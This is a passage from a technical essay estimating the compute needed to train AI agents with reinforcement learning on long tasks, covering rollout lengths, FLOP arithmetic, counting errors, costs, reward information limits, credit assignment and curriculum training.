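Most published rollout lengths are for software tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu gave an average for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, and a higher average for the newer tasks that frontier developers were training on. They write for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments. They also cited the research group Epoch AI's estimate that transcripts were growing fivefold a year, and extrapolated that growth to 2026. *Libra* (2026), a paper on managing GPUs during agent training, attributes the rollout lengths on two software tasks to the amount of text the tools returned.

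| Type of work | Rollout length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair, 1,000 tokens of tool output | Under 8,000 tokens | *Libra* |
| Software repair, 12,500 tokens of tool output | Over 21,000 tokens | *Libra* |
| SWE-bench Verified, average | About 20,000 tokens | Erdil and colleagues |
| Frontier training tasks in 2025, average | About 100,000 tokens | Erdil and colleagues |
| The same, extrapolated to 2026 | About 500,000 tokens | Erdil and colleagues |
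| Web research, longest rollouts | Over 256,000 tokens | Yang and colleagues |

Raw tool responses, which the agent reads rather than writes, make up at least 70% of the tokens in the research agents' rollouts, according to Yang and colleagues. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) summarises measurements of software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where eight models also read more tokens than they wrote. In the same measurements, agent tasks used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat exchange, and one run of a task could use up to 30 times as many as another run of the same task. A single run is therefore a poor guide to a task's token use, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports averages over four runs of each problem.

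Rollout length depends on the agent as well as the task. In the studies that *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reviews, token use is only weakly related to how difficult experts rate a task, and failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones. A developer who trains on tasks the model usually fails should therefore expect longer rollouts than a benchmark of completed tasks would suggest. Rollouts can also lengthen during training. In *Libra*, the average on one benchmark grew from about 2,500 tokens to 11,500. Reflection prevented this kind of growth with a length penalty, and the median response length in Beam's training stayed roughly stable except when the company changed the mix of tasks. Developers can therefore partly control how rollout length relates to task horizon.

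### A running example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on rollouts of 1 million tokens each, counting both reading and writing. This is twice the length that Erdil and colleagues extrapolated for 2026. At 8 FLOP per parameter,

8 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 10^6 tokens = 8 × 10^17 FLOP per rollout.

The developer has 10,000 tasks, runs 64 rollouts of each, and goes through the set five times. That makes 3.2 million rollouts and about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in all, excluding attention. Including attention, for a model with the dimensions given earlier, changes the total as follows.

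| Treatment of attention | FLOP per rollout | FLOP for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 8 × 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Sparse, adding at most a quarter | Up to 1 × 10^18 | Up to 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Full, in eight separate chunks of 125,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10^18 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Full, over the whole million tokens | 7.5 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^25 |

A developer using an older form of attention would need about nine times the basic figure. But DeepSeek has published its methods, so the basic figure is a fair starting point for new models, though it may be a little low.

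The number of rollouts is much less certain than the compute each one uses. Erdil and colleagues take their figure of 64 per task from the group size used for DeepSeek's R1 model, but a developer can choose another. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) presents a method that runs each task only once per pass and uses the saved rollouts for other tasks. With one rollout per task instead of 64 and everything else unchanged, the example would take 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Whether the model would learn as much depends on how useful each rollout is for training.

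### Where counts go wrong

Taking token counts from usage logs inflates estimates of agent training compute more than any other mistake. An agent calls its model once per step, and each call includes the whole conversation so far. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making coding agents cheaper, adds up four kinds of token over all calls: new input, input written to the provider's cache, input read from that cache, and output. This total is sensible for comparing what agents consume, but it counts earlier tokens again at every call. If the million-token rollout consists of 500 calls that each add 2,000 tokens, the total is about 250 million. Multiplying that by 8 FLOP per parameter gives an answer 250 times too high, because the model ran each token through its weights only once to generate the rollout and once more to learn from it.

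One exception is the training method in the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), for an agent that operates apps on a screen. Whole rollouts would be too long to train on at once, so the method treats each turn as a separate training example with its own history. If each example contained the full history, the program would process the early tokens hundreds of times. Shortening the history avoids most of this repetition.

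| Mistake | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counting context again at every call | About 250 times too high in the example | Cached input makes up nearly all the tokens |
| Using total instead of active parameters | About 21 times too high for Beam, with 501 billion in total and 23.4 billion active | FLOP per token reflect the model's full size |
| Counting only generation | Four times too low | The estimate uses 2 FLOP per parameter |
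| Counting only learning, as in pretraining | A quarter too low | The estimate uses 6 FLOP per parameter |
| Ignoring full attention in long contexts | About nine times too low at a million tokens | Cost per token is the same at any length |
| Counting only rollouts that the developer trained on | Low by the compute spent on discarded attempts | Rollouts equal updates times batch size exactly |

Discarded rollouts usually add relatively little compute, because the developer doesn't train on them. If the developer in the example discards one rollout in five before training, the compute for each remaining rollout rises from 8 × 10^17 to 8.5 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 6%.

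### What an environment costs in dollars

Two published estimates give the compute cost of each training environment in dollars. Erdil and colleagues valued the computing time at $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model. At that price, a rollout of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50, and a group of 64 costs $480. They assumed that a developer would reuse each environment in five training runs, which brings the total to $2,400. They argued that spending only $100 on building such an environment would waste the compute, and that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments and would profit from that spending.

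*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a lower figure. It estimates that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that the number of rollouts is 100 to 1,000. A commenter on the post thought this number of rollouts was 10 to 100 times too low, because developers would want about 100 updates with about 100 rollouts in each.

| Estimate | Cost per rollout | Rollouts per environment | Compute per environment |
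|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, one run | $7.50 | 64 | $480 |
| Erdil and colleagues, five runs | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Redwood Research | $0.10–$1 | 100–1,000 | $10–$1,000 |
| The commenter's count at Redwood Research's prices | $0.10–$1 | 10,000 | $1,000–$10,000 |

The commenter appears to have assigned all the rollouts in a training run to one environment. A batch of 100 rollouts normally covers several tasks, and the next batch covers others, so a run of 10,000 rollouts includes fewer than 10,000 for each task.

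Most of the gap in cost per rollout could come from the difference between retail prices and hardware costs. If a GPU rents for roughly $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP. A rollout of 500,000 tokens on the 100-billion-parameter model then costs about $0.56 including learning, which falls within Redwood Research's range. Generation usually runs well below that speed, so the true cost would be higher. The retail price includes the seller's margin and charges for reading at the normally higher rate for writing, but it doesn't cover learning.

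On the same assumptions, the whole running example costs about $3.6 million for hardware or $48 million at the Grok 4 price. Both would count as the same 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP under a compute cap, so a dollar figure is little help in judging compliance unless one knows how its author priced the tokens. Erdil and colleagues also spread their five uses over research and production runs, and a cap on the training of a single model might count only one of those runs.

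### Costs that a FLOP count misses

Generating a rollout takes only a third as many FLOP as learning from it, but usually much more time. This is because a model has to write tokens one after another, but can learn from all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel. In *Libra*'s tests, lengthening sequences from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens increased generation time 95-fold, from 30 seconds to 2,850, while training time rose only from 135 seconds to 527. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on speeding up generation, reports that rollouts took 81.8% of the running time when a small model was trained on software tasks, even though rollouts had four times as many GPUs as learning.

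Yang and colleagues found that rollouts took more than 90% of the time in each training step at a length of 128,000 tokens. Most of that time went to generating tokens, while the time spent on tools grew only in proportion to length. During generation, the GPU spends much of its time reading the key-value cache from memory and does little arithmetic. Multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's peak speed therefore greatly overestimates the FLOP used in long rollouts.

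The sandboxes in which agents run their commands use little compute by comparison. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) measured four kinds in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They work for Daytona, a sandbox provider, so they have reason to stress the differences. Start-up times varied by a factor of up to 110 for a trivial command, but for a realistic job the slowest took only about twice as long to start as the fastest. A rollout of 150 actions took 23 to 43 seconds of sandbox time, not counting the model. At that rate, the 3.2 million rollouts of the running example would need about 21,000 to 38,000 worker-hours, or a day or two on a thousand machines. More actions or slow tools, such as a test suite that runs for an hour, would raise this. Preparing sandboxes in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that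 has handled millions of sandboxes, found that doing so made grading start sooner but tied up more processors, and could not show that training sped up overall.

When rollouts vary in length, a developer who waits for every rollout in a batch before updating the model has to wait for the slowest one. *Heddle* (2026) reports a slowest rollout that took more than four times as long as the median. The spread was much wider at Reflection, where Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes and about 2% took longer than an hour. In roughly one training step in five, at least one rollout took more than six hours.

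Reflection avoided the wait with asynchronous training, in which the model learns from finished rollouts while others are still running. It loaded new weights into rollouts in progress, so different versions of the model could write different parts of one rollout. On average, the tokens Beam learned from were five versions out of date. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a similar scheme that pauses a long rollout at each update and resumes it with the new weights.

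This keeps the GPUs busy but can shift training away from the longest tasks. Reflection gave each kind of task a deadline and discarded the rollouts that missed it. Short rollouts also finish first, so the earliest batches contain too many of them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes correcting this by sorting finished rollouts by length and drawing each batch from the whole range. Solar Open 2's training also excluded out-of-date tokens from the learning step, so part of a long rollout may use compute without contributing to learning.

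### Calendar time, and tasks nobody can replay

More GPUs allow more rollouts at once but don't make a single rollout finish much sooner. If a model writes 100 tokens per second and 300,000 of the million tokens are its own, it spends 50 minutes writing. A three-day rollout must therefore either contain many more tokens, about 26 million if the model writes the whole time, or consist mostly of waiting for something outside the model.

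Updates add further delay because each one starts from the weights the last one produced. If training takes 500 updates and each has to wait for a new set of three-day rollouts, training lasts 1,500 days, or more than four years. If the developer can make five updates while each set is running, it lasts 300 days. Training on shorter tasks while waiting would make better use of the time, but it wouldn't deliver feedback on the three-day tasks any sooner. If the tasks consist mostly of waiting, a developer could run out of time long before reaching a compute cap.

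In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that many tasks don't allow this kind of training. He calls a task grindable if a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that starts from the same state each time. Coding is grindable because a thousand agents can each have an identical copy of a repository. Buying something on Amazon is just as easy to verify, but Amazon would notice a thousand bots trying the same checkout and block them. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason agents have improved more slowly at using ordinary software than at coding. Developers can build copies of sites and apps, but that takes a lot of labour, at least until AI systems can write the copies themselves.

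Patel doubts that anyone can build such a copy for starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. Each attempt changes the world it takes place in, and the result may take months or years to arrive. A developer can't run 64 attempts from the same starting point to see which decision mattered. An agent that mostly waits uses few FLOP, but that doesn't make the work easy to learn. He considers it an open question whether agents trained on enough grindable tasks would become good at the others without practising them.

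## Counting the rollouts needed to learn

Estimates of the compute in one long rollout differ by perhaps a factor of ten. Estimates of how many rollouts a model needs could differ by far more, because a long rollout with a single outcome reward may teach the model very little. A pass-or-fail score contains at most one bit of information. On a hard task, the agent may fail almost every time, and when it does succeed, the score doesn't show which of its thousands of choices were responsible.

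Low information alone makes total compute grow in proportion to rollout length. Rare success and poor credit assignment can make it grow much faster, but only under some conditions.

### One bit for a million tokens

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compares how much information a model can learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each next-token prediction. A model that already knows how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn per token. Once pretraining is well under way, the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain.

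For reinforcement learning, Ord divides the single bit in a pass-or-fail score by the length of the rollout. He takes 10,000 tokens as typical for the first reasoning models, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For agents, he starts from METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 model, which allowed about 16 million tokens per task, and guesses that 1 million of these were output. Pretraining provides about 3 million bits over 1 million tokens, so he concludes that reinforcement learning on tasks this long provides roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP.

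Ord checks the 3 bits against the size of GPT-4, which he takes to have 10^12 parameters and 10^13 tokens of training data. The parameters take up 3 × 10^13 bits, or 3 bits per training token. But this assumes that every bit of every weight is usable. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, which would give GPT-4 0.2 bits per token. Even then, a million tokens of pretraining would leave 200,000 bits in the weights, compared with at most 1 bit from the rollout.

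The ceiling is lower when the result is easy to predict. If the model succeeds with probability s, the score contains on average

−s log₂(s) − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits. At 50% success this is exactly 1 bit. At 1% it is 0.08 bits, because 99 scores out of 100 only confirm what anyone would have guessed. It is also 0.08 bits at 99%. Ord notes that this could be a problem for developers who want very reliable agents, since they would have to keep training on tasks that the model already does well.

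Dwarkesh Patel contrasts this with supervised learning by measuring the bits learned per sample. If the answer is a single token to which the model gives a 1% chance, seeing the answer teaches the model 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as a pass-or-fail score on its own guess. Patel also argues that raising a success rate from 0.001% to 0.01% takes about as much compute as raising it from 0.01% to 0.1%. A model that learned by trial and error from the start would therefore spend most of its training at success rates where the scores contain almost no information.

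Thinking Machines gives a short proof of the ceiling for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. The update from one rollout is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change in weights that would make the rollout more probable, and it doesn't depend on how the developer scores the rollout. The number is the score relative to the average, so any information in the update about what the developer wants must come from the number. If the number can take only two values, it can't carry more than 1 bit, however large the model is.

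The proof doesn't cover every way of learning from a rollout. An algorithm that also trained the agent to predict what the environment would do next could extract much more information, since long rollouts contain a lot of tool output to predict. Ord mentions that graded scores could provide more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits.

Ord cautions that his ratio compares upper limits on the information available, not how much the model learns, and that a model may use this information poorly in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of pretraining is spent on details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

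The ratio also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, but the claim about long autonomy depends on how long tasks compare with short ones. Suppose a model needs a million bits to acquire some skill, and the developer picks tasks the model completes half the time. It then needs at least a million rollouts, whether each has 10,000 tokens or a million. The longer rollouts take 100 times the compute, which is the earlier case of a = 1 and b = 0. The number of rollouts also rises only if longer tasks require more bits, the model succeeds at them less often, or it uses each score less efficiently.

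### When almost every attempt fails

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of T steps with probability p^T. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 37% of tasks with 100 steps but only about 0.004% of tasks with 1,000, so it needs about 23,000 attempts on average to complete a 1,000-step task once.

A group of 64 rollouts with no successes gives the model nothing to learn from. If the success rate is s, the chance of this is (1 − s)^64, which is 53% when s is 1%.

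| Success rate | Most information per rollout | Groups of 64 with identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 53% |
| 50% | 1 bit | Practically none |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 53% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 94% |
| 0.004% | 0.0007 bits | 99.7% |

When a group contains a single success, standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the successful rollout a weight of about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13. So the model learns nothing from most groups and then gets a strong push towards whatever happened in one rollout. Patel describes this as a second problem with low success rates, in addition to the shortage of bits.

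The same limit applies to single choices within a rollout. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) shows that where success is rare, actions that make it much more likely must also be rare. If the agent's chance of success from some point is 1%, at most one in ten of the actions it samples there can raise that chance by 10 percentage points or more. If more did, the average chance of success across its actions would be higher than 1%.

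Failed groups take less compute than useful ones because the developer can skip the learning step when all the scores are the same. A rollout in such a group takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 8, but this helps little when 997 groups in 1,000 fail.

But p^T often exaggerates the difficulty of long tasks, because most mistakes aren't fatal. A coding agent that breaks something usually sees an error message and tries again. If an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but recovers from 90% of those mistakes, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, and it completes 37% of tasks with 1,000 steps. The formula also treats failures at different steps as independent. An agent may fail a task because it lacks one piece of knowledge, and with that knowledge it may succeed however many steps there are.

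Because success falls exponentially with the number of steps, a small gain in per-step reliability can greatly improve success on long tasks. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability raises success at 1,000 steps from 0.004% to 37%, and any training that makes the model better at individual steps can provide that gain. A developer can also choose tasks near the model's 50% time horizon, where a score contains the most information. Failed exploration therefore wastes a huge amount of compute if a developer trains a weak model directly on very long tasks, but very little if the developer waits until the model sometimes succeeds.

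### One reward shared among many tokens

Even at a 50% success rate, longer rollouts might make each score harder to learn from. Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI derived the effect in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In a basic policy-gradient method, the update from one rollout is

(R − R̄) × (g₁ + g₂ + ... + g_T)

where R is the reward, R̄ is the average reward, and g_t is the direction in which the weights would have to change to make the agent's t-th action more probable. For a language model, each token is an action.

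Making one token more probable makes the alternatives less probable, so g_t averages out to zero over the tokens the model might have chosen. This is true whatever came before, which means that the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If each has variance v, the sum has variance T × v. And if the reward depends only weakly on any one token, the variance of the whole update is roughly

Var(R) × T × v

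so it grows in proportion to T. (In the digit experiments of Hilton and colleagues, noise grew for the opposite reason: the algorithm credited one action with many rewards, not many actions with one reward.)

Doubling the number of tokens in a rollout therefore doubles the number of rollouts needed to keep the noise the same, and each rollout takes twice the compute. Total compute then grows as T², which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 1.

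Besides a single reward at the end, this result requires two assumptions, neither of which is generally true. Each token has to add about the same amount of noise, and the useful part of the update, its average over many rollouts, must not get stronger as rollouts get longer. When a model is almost certain of the next token, such as a closing bracket, that token adds almost no noise on average, so T should count only the points at which the model might have done something else.

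How much this matters depends on whether the steps of a long task use the same skills. Suppose one mistake ruins the task, and the developer always picks tasks that the model completes half the time. For a task of T steps, the chance of a mistake at each step is then about 0.69/T, or 0.7% for 100 steps and 0.07% for 1,000. If every step uses the same skill, and a single weight controls that skill, each step adds noise in proportion to its chance of a mistake, so the total noise is the same for 1,000 steps as for 100. The signal is also the same, because a tiny improvement in the skill helps at every step. The longer task therefore needs no more rollouts, and compute grows only in proportion to length.

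If every step instead uses a different skill with its own weight, each rollout tests each skill only once, on a step where the model rarely fails. The signal for each weight and its variance both shrink as 1/T. The number of rollouts needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the signal, so it grows as T, and total compute grows as T².

Most long jobs probably fall between these extremes. An agent repairing software reads files and runs tests hundreds of times, so longer rollouts give it more practice at both, but it may choose its overall approach only once. A million-token rollout can also contain many choices that don't matter, which add noise but no signal. Li points out that a model may be very unsure which of several paraphrases to write even though all of them lead to the same result.

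The literature on language-model agents supports the direction of the effect more than its size. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) traces instability in long-horizon training to noisy gradients and argues that methods without a critic struggle to reduce the noise. Group-relative training compares every action with the average score of the whole group. This comparison is fair for the first action, when all the rollouts are in the same situation, but not for the hundredth, when one rollout may be nearly finished and another beyond recovery. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, accepts that long horizons make learning harder but says that the variance "does not obey a universal horizon-only multiplier". The variance also depends on the baseline, the correlation between the actions' gradients and the rollouts the model produces.

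### Critics, and a test on Sudoku

For tasks where one mistake is fatal, Li derives that the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially, not linearly, with the number of remaining steps. For example, an agent might have an even chance of choosing correctly between two options, and then have to get every remaining step right, with 99% reliability at each step. Estimating the value of the correct choice with a signal as large as the noise takes about 7 rollouts if 100 steps remain, and about 93,000 if 1,000 remain. Starting many new attempts from the same point doesn't avoid this, since each attempt still has to get through the remaining steps.

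A critic can avoid it in principle, because the algorithm can compare the critic's predictions before and after an action without waiting for the end of the rollout. But the critic's error has to be small relative to the true chance of success, so an error of one percentage point makes it useless when that chance is 0.1%. In environments with some randomness, part of the noise remains even with a perfect critic.

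Salimans and colleagues note that developers can also discount later rewards, which shortens the credit horizon. This worked well for Atari games, where an action's effects soon fade. But discounting introduces a bias when effects last, as they do when an agent makes a bad design decision on the first day of a project. Salimans and colleagues proposed evolution strategies instead, which don't assign credit to actions. The algorithm creates versions of the model by making random changes to its weights, runs a rollout with each version, and moves the weights towards the versions that scored well. The noise in this update doesn't grow with the number of steps, although it can grow with the number of independent things the model has to learn.

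*Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, could fill at most one cell per turn and received a reward only for a finished puzzle, so a rewarded rollout needed at least as many turns as there were empty cells. PPO is a policy-gradient method with a critic.

| | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
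|---|---|---|---|
| Success before training | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| Success after GRPO (better of two settings) | 85% | 68% | 41% |
| Success after PPO | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| Success after evolution strategies | 90% | 63% | 53% |
| Compute for GRPO | 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 10.9 × 10^18 FLOP |

Evolution strategies did best on the longest puzzles but not on the shorter ones, as the linear-noise argument predicts. With rewards only at the end, PPO's critic never learned to predict success reliably, and PPO collapsed. A critic is meant to help when rewards are scarce, but it also needs enough rewards to learn from.

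The GRPO results don't look like compute growing with the square of length. Tripling the number of cells raised compute 3.4 times, and success rose by 30 percentage points instead of 22. The comparison is loose because the starting success rates differ and longer puzzles are harder in other ways. The experiment is also small, with 32 puzzles per evaluation, so the 12.5-point lead of evolution strategies on the longest puzzles amounts to four puzzles. The paper's error bars come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training. Fifteen turns is very short for an agent in 2026.

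### How much does a pretrained model have left to learn?

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models at mathematics and programming, although Ord's ratio might suggest that it should barely work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post by a former believer in Ord's reasoning, offers the explanation that most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas every bit of an outcome reward concerns success at the task. A few such bits may be enough if the model already has the skills and needs only a small push towards using them. The post also says that strong gains can appear after as few as ten updates, and that training a model token by token on its own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it supplies far more bits. It gives no data for either claim and describes itself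 as speculative.

Experiments with small weight updates provide better evidence. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, whose size depends on its rank. Thinking Machines trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 rollouts of each. Under the one-bit ceiling, the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits. Training a correction of rank 1, the smallest possible, with 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all the weights.

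Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further by training only a handful of numbers, shared across all the layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91% by setting just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. With 120 numbers it reached 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Averaged over GSM8K and five harder sets of problems, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the gain from training every weight.

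Thirteen numbers can't store much new mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mostly changed its style, such as by making it write longer answers. Part of the 15-point improvement could also come from learning the expected format, because a separate table in their paper, which takes its baseline from other work, lists the same untrained model at 88% on GSM8K instead of 76%.

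Similar results have come from several other groups:

- *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained small corrections to imitate models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Corrections with less than 0.5% of the parameters, trained on 100 problems, matched those models' accuracy in maths.
- *Tina* applied low-rank reinforcement learning to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and reports results competitive with much more expensive training of the same base model.
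- *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found low-rank updates outside maths, in models that turn images and instructions into physical actions.

Small updates aren't always enough. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), which limited training to 24 hours, two general-purpose models with 1.5 billion parameters learned more at rank 256 than at lower ranks, while two other models became unstable at high rank. *Structure Over Scale* (2026), using a single random seed, found that results were stable at low ranks but collapsed at ranks of 128 and above. It attributes the collapse to LoRA's training dynamics, and other kinds of correction stayed trainable over a wider range. High-rank failures like these are therefore weak evidence of how much information a task requires.

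A small update can still take many rollouts to learn. On GSM8K, Morris and colleagues made three passes through 7,500 problems with four rollouts per problem each time, so they used 90,000 rollouts to set 208 bits. The number of rollouts depends on how hard the right change is to find, as well as on its size in bits. LoRA does save some compute per rollout. According to Thinking Machines, it needs about two-thirds of the usual FLOP in the learning step, which would lower the total for a rollout from 8 to about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

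These language-model experiments also used short answers. Morris and colleagues allowed at most 4,096 tokens, and Thinking Machines limited its runs on a larger and harder set of problems to 8,192. No one knows whether a model needs equally little information to go from hour-long jobs to week-long ones. If week-long jobs depend mainly on general habits, such as keeping notes and checking one's own work, a few bits might be enough, and the model could practise those habits at many points in each rollout. If the jobs depend on knowing which early decisions cause trouble later in each line of work, the model has much more to learn and gets less practice at each part.

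Ord leans towards the second possibility. To reconcile his ratio with the success of reinforcement learning, he suggests that it teaches narrow skills in depth, and he expects fewer surprising abilities in areas that developers didn't train on. (In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses benchmark results to argue separately that its gains take a lot of compute.) The blog post that disputes his pessimism agrees with him on this point. It argues that reinforcement learning works only where the model starts close to the goal, which is why developers first train models on examples of agents at work. Those examples are dense in information and take little compute per bit to learn from, so they can teach much of what the model would otherwise have to learn from rollouts.

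In the running example, the developer could replace every group that contains no success and skip the learning step for the failed groups. If the success rate stays at 1%, total compute would then rise from 2.6 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the success rate stays at 0.004%, total compute would rise to about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 90 times the original estimate, not counting any extra compute needed because of noisier gradients.

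## Correcting for training that starts short or stays short

In the last calculation, training a model on million-token tasks that it almost never completes took 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer can avoid most of that compute by starting with short tasks and lengthening them as the model improves. How much this curriculum saves depends on how many full-length rollouts the model still needs at the end. Some methods omit full-length rollouts altogether, which would save far more if it works for the tasks that matter.

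### Chaining school maths problems

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems by chaining questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so that the answer to each question became a number in the next. In one example, the first answer is the $10 a babysitter earns for 50 minutes' work. The second question is about a wallet that costs ten times that amount. The answer to that question, 5, becomes the number of pages in a letter that someone writes to two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. It is rewarded only if this final number is right, so a mistake at any step can lose it the whole reward.

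They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters in five stages, first on single questions, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage had 200 updates, each using 16 attempts at one problem. For comparison, they trained three other copies of the model with the same total compute: one only on single questions, one only on chains of five, and one on a random mixture of all five lengths.

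| Training | 1 question | Chain of 2 | Chain of 3 | Chain of 4 | Chain of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single questions only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Random mixture | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Practising only chains of five made the model slightly worse at them. At its initial success rate of 3.6%, about 56% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success, so it would learn nothing from them. After the first four stages of the curriculum, the model solved 9.2% of chains of five, which would reduce the share of groups with no success to 21%. The random mixture did worse than no training on every chain, which is strange because it included plenty of easy problems. This may be due more to the instability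 of a small run than to mixing lengths.

Compute estimates depend on how much the model had improved at each length before it trained on that length. By the end of the single-question stage, the model had made 21% of the gain on chains of two that it would make by the end of the next stage, which trained on them. The equivalent figures were 48% for chains of three, 77% for four and 91% for five. The last 200 updates, on chains of five, raised accuracy on those chains by only 0.6 percentage points. If this pattern continued, later stages could be very short. But it comes from one small model that still failed nine in ten chains of five, and it could also mean that training had stopped working.

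The curriculum also helped on problems unlike those in training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a much harder maths competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single questions. On chains of six to eight questions, which the model had never trained on, accuracy rose from almost zero to between 2% and 4%.

### From exponential to polynomial growth

Motwani and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for curricula. In their simplified model, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the number of rollouts in the batch times the chance of completing the whole chain. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It completes 50 steps in a row about 0.0014% of the time, so, ignoring constants, a useful update takes about 70,000 rollouts. A curriculum instead adds one step at a time and moves on only when the model has nearly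 mastered it. The batch then has to grow only in proportion to the number of steps. For a final model that completes 50 steps half the time, that means about 72 rollouts per update.

This is the exponential saving the paper claims, and it depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps. It also assumes that each position in the chain has its own skill, which practice on shorter chains can't improve, so the developer has to train at every length. In 2025, Motwani and colleagues wrote that curriculum training "achieves" this saving, but in the abstract of the conference version, *h1* (2026), they wrote "could achieve".

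Polynomial growth can still be steep. If each of the H stages takes a fixed number of updates, and each update takes a number of rollouts proportional to H, the total number of rollouts grows as H² and the number of tokens as H³, so a task ten times as long would take about a thousand times the compute. One factor of H comes from assuming that every length needs its own stage. A developer can skip most of the stages when the same skill works at many lengths.

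### Buying long data with compute

Long problems with checkable answers are scarcer than short ones, so Motwani and colleagues also tested how few long ones they could use. With 100 problems at each length from one to four questions, the model solved 16.6% of four-question chains. They then cut the number of four-question chains to 50, added shorter problems to keep the total at 400, and trained until the model stopped improving. It solved 15% or 16% of four-question chains, depending on the mix, but processed 24% to 28% more tokens. With 25 four-question chains, it solved 15.5% and processed 32% more tokens.

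Compute can therefore make up for a lack of long problems. A developer under a compute cap would want to do the reverse and use more long problems to save compute, which also seems possible. In a simpler experiment, where a small model learned multiplication from worked examples, the model reached a given accuracy with less compute when the data had more long examples, but past a certain point, adding more slowed learning. Better long environments could similarly reduce the compute needed to train agents.

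All of this was done at a tiny scale. The longest rollout in the main experiment was 1,536 tokens, about the length of one step in the debugging job described at the beginning.

### Raising the limit on an agent's turns

For agents, developers can apply a curriculum by limiting the number of turns and raising the limit in stages. A turn is one action and the environment's response. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports results for this method on web-search tasks. A fixed limit of 10 turns let the agent explore more, but training often collapsed as the agent began to repeat itself. A fixed limit of 5 turns was stable but held performance down. Raising the limit in stages gave better results than either. Across 27 tasks, including web browsing, games and simulated science experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 33.65 points higher than it had before training, so the staged limit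 accounts for only part of the gain.

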